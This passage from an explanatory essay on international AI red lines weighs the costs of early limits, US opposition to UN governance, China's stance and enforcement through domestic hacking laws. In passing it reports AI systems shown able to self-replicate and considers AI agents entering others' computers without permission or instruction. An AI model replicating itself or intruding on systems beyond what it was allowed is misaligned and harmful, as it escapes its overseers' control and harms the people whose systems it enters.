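This argument is a good reason not to sign lines that nobody intends to enforce. It applies less to the AI lines that companies and researchers have reported crossing so far. Governments stayed silent when the Fudan team announced that two systems could replicate and when OpenAI declared Astra to be Critical, but none had promised to act, so their silence is weak evidence of what they would do under a treaty. If governments sign one, they could start with a narrow line and a small penalty that each would be willing to impose on its own companies.

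### The cost of drawing lines early

Early lines can block useful work, a concern the United States has stressed. Its representative Lauren Lovelace told the General Assembly in February that the country would do all it could to accelerate AI innovation, and Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In cybersecurity, finding a flaw is the first step in both exploiting and repairing it, so a ban on every model at OpenAI's Critical level would have kept Astra from the people who protect hospitals and power stations as well as from criminals.

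A red line's drawbacks depend on what it restricts. A rule against AI agents entering computers without permission would have blocked none of Astra's lawful uses, but MIRI's proposed compute limit would prohibit new training runs the size of DeepSeek-R1's, so its supporters have to argue that the danger justifies the ban.

If governments wait until they are certain of a danger before they start negotiating, they will probably finish too late to prevent it. OpenAI went from its first model rated High in cybersecurity to its first rated Critical in about seven months, while the states discussing autonomous weapons have just given themselves two more years.

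### Whether American opposition rules out an agreement

The United States opposes global governance of AI on principle. Lovelace said in February that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate" and warned against giving authority to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. CNews reports that the American representative took the same position at the Security Council in September, while China called for restrictions and close cooperation. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said the opposing view served some major powers' attempt to keep their technological superiority.

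Each position suits the country that holds it. The leader in a race has more to lose from a common limit, while a country that is behind gives up little by supporting one. Schelling's players often accepted an unfavourable focal point, but unlike these two governments, they could not argue for another.

The United States objects mostly to international bodies with authority over AI, and a red line does not always need one. The wartime limits that Schelling studied had no institution behind them. Both the Biden and Trump administrations reached understandings with China about human control of military decisions, and an agreement between the two countries would cover most of the leading developers. But it would not bind other countries, and without an international inspector, each government would have to rely on its own intelligence or on what the other chose to disclose.

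Others object that treaty talks distract from existing laws. Matthias Spielkamp, head of the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, argues that governments are losing control of AI companies, not of the technology. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he said a global agreement would take years, but the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing European legislation and the laws against hacking. He thinks the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would quickly end the irresponsible behaviour.

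Domestic law could work well for the simplest conduct lines, since a rule against agents entering other people's computers is close to what hacking laws already prohibit. Prosecutors might struggle to prove intent when nobody told the agents to attack, so legislators may have to make companies liable for what their agents do. But a court in Berlin or California has little power over a developer in Beijing, and domestic law would not reassure a government that worries mainly about a rival's laboratory.
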